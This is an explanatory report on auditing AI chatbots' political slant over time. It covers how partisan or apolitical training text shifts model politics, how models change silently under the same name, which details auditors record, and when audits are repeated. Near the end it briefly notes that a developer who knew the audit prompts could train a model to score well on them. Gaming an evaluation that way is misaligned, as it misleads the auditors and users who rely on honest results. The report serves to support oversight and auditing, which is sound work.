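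Adding 2026 articles to a newspaper's archive leaves the 2005 articles unchanged, so an auditor can score the new ones separately and rescore the old ones with a better method. An update to a chatbot, however, can change its answer to any question, and the old answers are lost unless someone saved them. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers studying how chatbots' answers affected a past vote can't collect those answers afterwards. They recommend asking chatbots a wide range of questions daily or weekly and keeping the responses.

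Repeated audits would take less work if an auditor could run an association test on the new training text instead of collecting thousands of answers from the model. That would work only if the slant of the text predicted both the direction and the size of the change in the model's slant.

### Training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They scored the models on the Political Compass Test. Models trained on left- or right-leaning text generally moved in that direction. In the clearest case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian).

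The slant of the training text poorly predicted how much the scores changed. Most shifts were small, and neither more text nor longer training pushed the scores to the extremes. RoBERTa's social score shifted by an average of 1.60 after training on the Reddit collections and 0.64 after training on the news collections. Röttger and colleagues shifted another model's economic score by 2.4 points by rewording the question, so some of the smaller shifts might not appear with a different prompt.

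Feng and colleagues also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall performance changed little, but the versions made different mistakes. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored higher, at 86.9 to 86.2. Versions of each leaning were also stricter with misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning. These differences again matched the slant of the training text, though in hate-speech detection they were only a point or two.

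The format of the training text matters as well as its slant. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, training the finished models further on a smaller dataset of posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. Training on unstructured text did little to move the model in the intended direction, but it worked much better after another model had written an instruction for each post to answer. An association test on the posts wouldn't detect this difference, because adding an instruction doesn't change a post's wording.

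Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained one copy of a model on Wikipedia and another on Grokipedia, using articles about the same 52,304 subjects. Both copies received extra training, so any difference between them should come from the encyclopaedias. Simulated users then argued with each copy over five turns, and the researchers measured how often it accepted their arguments. The table shows how much more often the models accepted arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones, in percentage points after statistical adjustment.

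| Model | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 | −1.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.6 | 0.1 | −8.5 |

An auditor would expect this direction, since Grokipedia's articles are more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. But the same text moved the smaller model about 70% further than the larger one, so an auditor who used the smaller model's result to predict the larger one's would have overestimated the change by that much.

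### Political changes from other kinds of text

A model's politics can also change when the training text contains almost no politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to prefer the high-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday facts. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed the political content they found.

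They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. The lean varied by topic, and right-leaning statements did better on taxes. An association test on the training text would have found almost no political language, so it could not have predicted the direction or size of this lean.

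Style explains little of the result. A simple model based on three-word sequences showed a similar pattern for only one of the four datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and the left-leaning ones may have sounded more like statements of fact, which is another possible explanation. The study tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot trained with them would change.

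Predictions based on a text's political associations can also fail. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name Southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Instead, both changed in similar ways, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. The models may have learned to give opinions, or the training may have made them less coherent, since one explained a rating on abortion with a sentence about taco ingredients. The study is small, with about 100 training examples per model and nine test questions, but its results clearly differed from the prediction.

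Other changes spread well beyond the subject of the training text. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics text with a left-wing or right-wing slant. When asked about Black people, a right-wing version attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Left-wing versions became more open to political violence. These changes matched the slant of the training text, but an association test on economic words wouldn't have shown how far they would spread.

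### The model's starting point

Two models can also learn different values from identical text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and from Google's Gemma on the same human preference data. The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers traced the difference to the original models. These values aren't party positions, but the result is another reason not to predict a model's slant from its latest training text alone.

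Studying every stage of training doesn't fully solve the problem. Ceron and colleagues could do this for Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training text and 6.3 to 1 in the first post-training dataset. The correlation between the stances in the text and in the model's answers rose only from about 0.92 to 0.96. With eight policy issues, the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely. The model's stances also pointed the same way before and after post-training, so it is hard to tell how much the more lopsided post-training text affected them.

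Post-training can also make answers more balanced without removing the partisan direction inside the model, as Tam found with Llama. An association test on training text can therefore help an auditor decide what to check, but it can't replace an audit of the new version's answers.

### The same model name a year later

A model's answers can change over time under the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. The founders' profiles differed only in university and name, which suggested gender and origin. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

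GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models in the first audit that was still available to Facchini under the same name a year later. The name included a release date, which is supposed to identify a fixed version, and the prompts were identical. The table shows four of the nine effects Facchini measured, each as a difference in the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
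|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university against non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name against white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university against American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Female founder against male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

A joint test found that the nine effects had changed over the year (*p* = 0.005). However, when Facchini treated the founders' names as the sample, no single change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Each audit of GPT-4.1 used 5,400 calls but only 36 names, and repeating each name 150 times doesn't enlarge the sample of names. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular change, such as the disappearance of the advantage for French names.

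The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI says in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure can alter the output of an unchanged model, but this doesn't establish that it happened to GPT-4.1 between the audits. Facchini's 2025 records don't include the model name that the server returned, so OpenAI may instead have replaced the model without announcing it. Some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4.1's results barely changed between September and October 2026, but the effect of an elite university on Claude Fable 5.1's investments rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks. With only one repeat per model, Facchini couldn't tell whether that was a real change.

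Newer models showed the bias in different ways. Among the founders who received money, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities an average of €30,435 more than the others, and its successor gave them €9,403 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who remeasured only the average amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

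### What carries over to political audits

Any audit of a model that someone else hosts faces the same practical problems. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From that day, a political score for the older model no longer described what users received when they requested it. Developers may also give little warning. OpenAI promises in its policy to give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model.

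Political slant may change by as much as the effects in the investment study, and its direction may be as stable, but both claims are conjecture. Models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs of the basic test, and Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has this bias. A left lean is also common across models, but developers test and adjust political behaviour, so that lean may change faster than the preference for elite universities.

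Political slant could also move from one measure to another, as DeepSeek's bias did, so auditors testing a new version should repeat every measure, including the refusal rate for each side.

### What to record

An auditor should save:

- the model name requested, the name the server returned and any version code
- the date and time of each call, and whether it went through an app or directly to the model
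- the exact prompts, including the system prompt if it is available
- the language, temperature, reasoning setting and length limit
- whether search was on, and which pages it returned
- every answer in full, including refusals and empty answers
- the version and instructions of any model used as a judge

The judge belongs on the list because its developer can update it too. An auditor who has saved the old answers can rescore them with the updated judge, and any consistent change in the scores must come from the judge.

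### When to repeat the audit

New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, and each audit counts for up to a year. Facchini recommends tying new audits to changes in the model instead of a fixed interval. For a political audit, the rules might look like this:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, any fine-tuning, or a redirect to another model | The full audit |
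| New system prompt, safety filter, search tool or default settings | The full audit, even if the weights are the same |
| New judge | The scoring of saved answers, with a new check against human labels |
| No announced change | A short, regular check with fixed prompts |

The first rule covers fine-tuning for purposes unrelated to politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that fine-tuning models on tasks such as classification and summarisation changed their political scores, and that the effect depended on the prompt. A company that adapts a model for customer service therefore can't rely on the developer's score and should test the adapted model with several prompts. It should also test every language it offers, because earlier research that Ceron and colleagues cite found that steering a model's politics in one language affects its answers in others.

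The second rule covers changes such as Anthropic's relaunch of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, which added a new safety filter but left the weights unchanged. A filter that blocks more requests from one political side could change the slant of what users receive.

The regular check works best with the same prompts each time. Take the invented chatbot whose scores have a variance of 0.04 between prompts and 0.09 between answers to the same prompt. With 50 new prompts in each check and two answers to each, the standard error of the difference between two checks is

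√(2 × (0.04 / 50 + 0.09 / 100)) ≈ 0.058

If the prompts stay the same and an update moves them all by a similar amount, the variation between prompts cancels out:

√(2 × 0.09 / 100) ≈ 0.042

At the usual 95% level, the auditor could then detect a change of about 0.08 instead of 0.11. But the result would apply only to those 50 prompts. The auditor should keep them private, because a developer who knew them could train the model to do well on them. In a year of weekly checks, two or three would typically cross the threshold by chance, so the auditor should repeat any check that crosses it and run the full audit if the change appears again.
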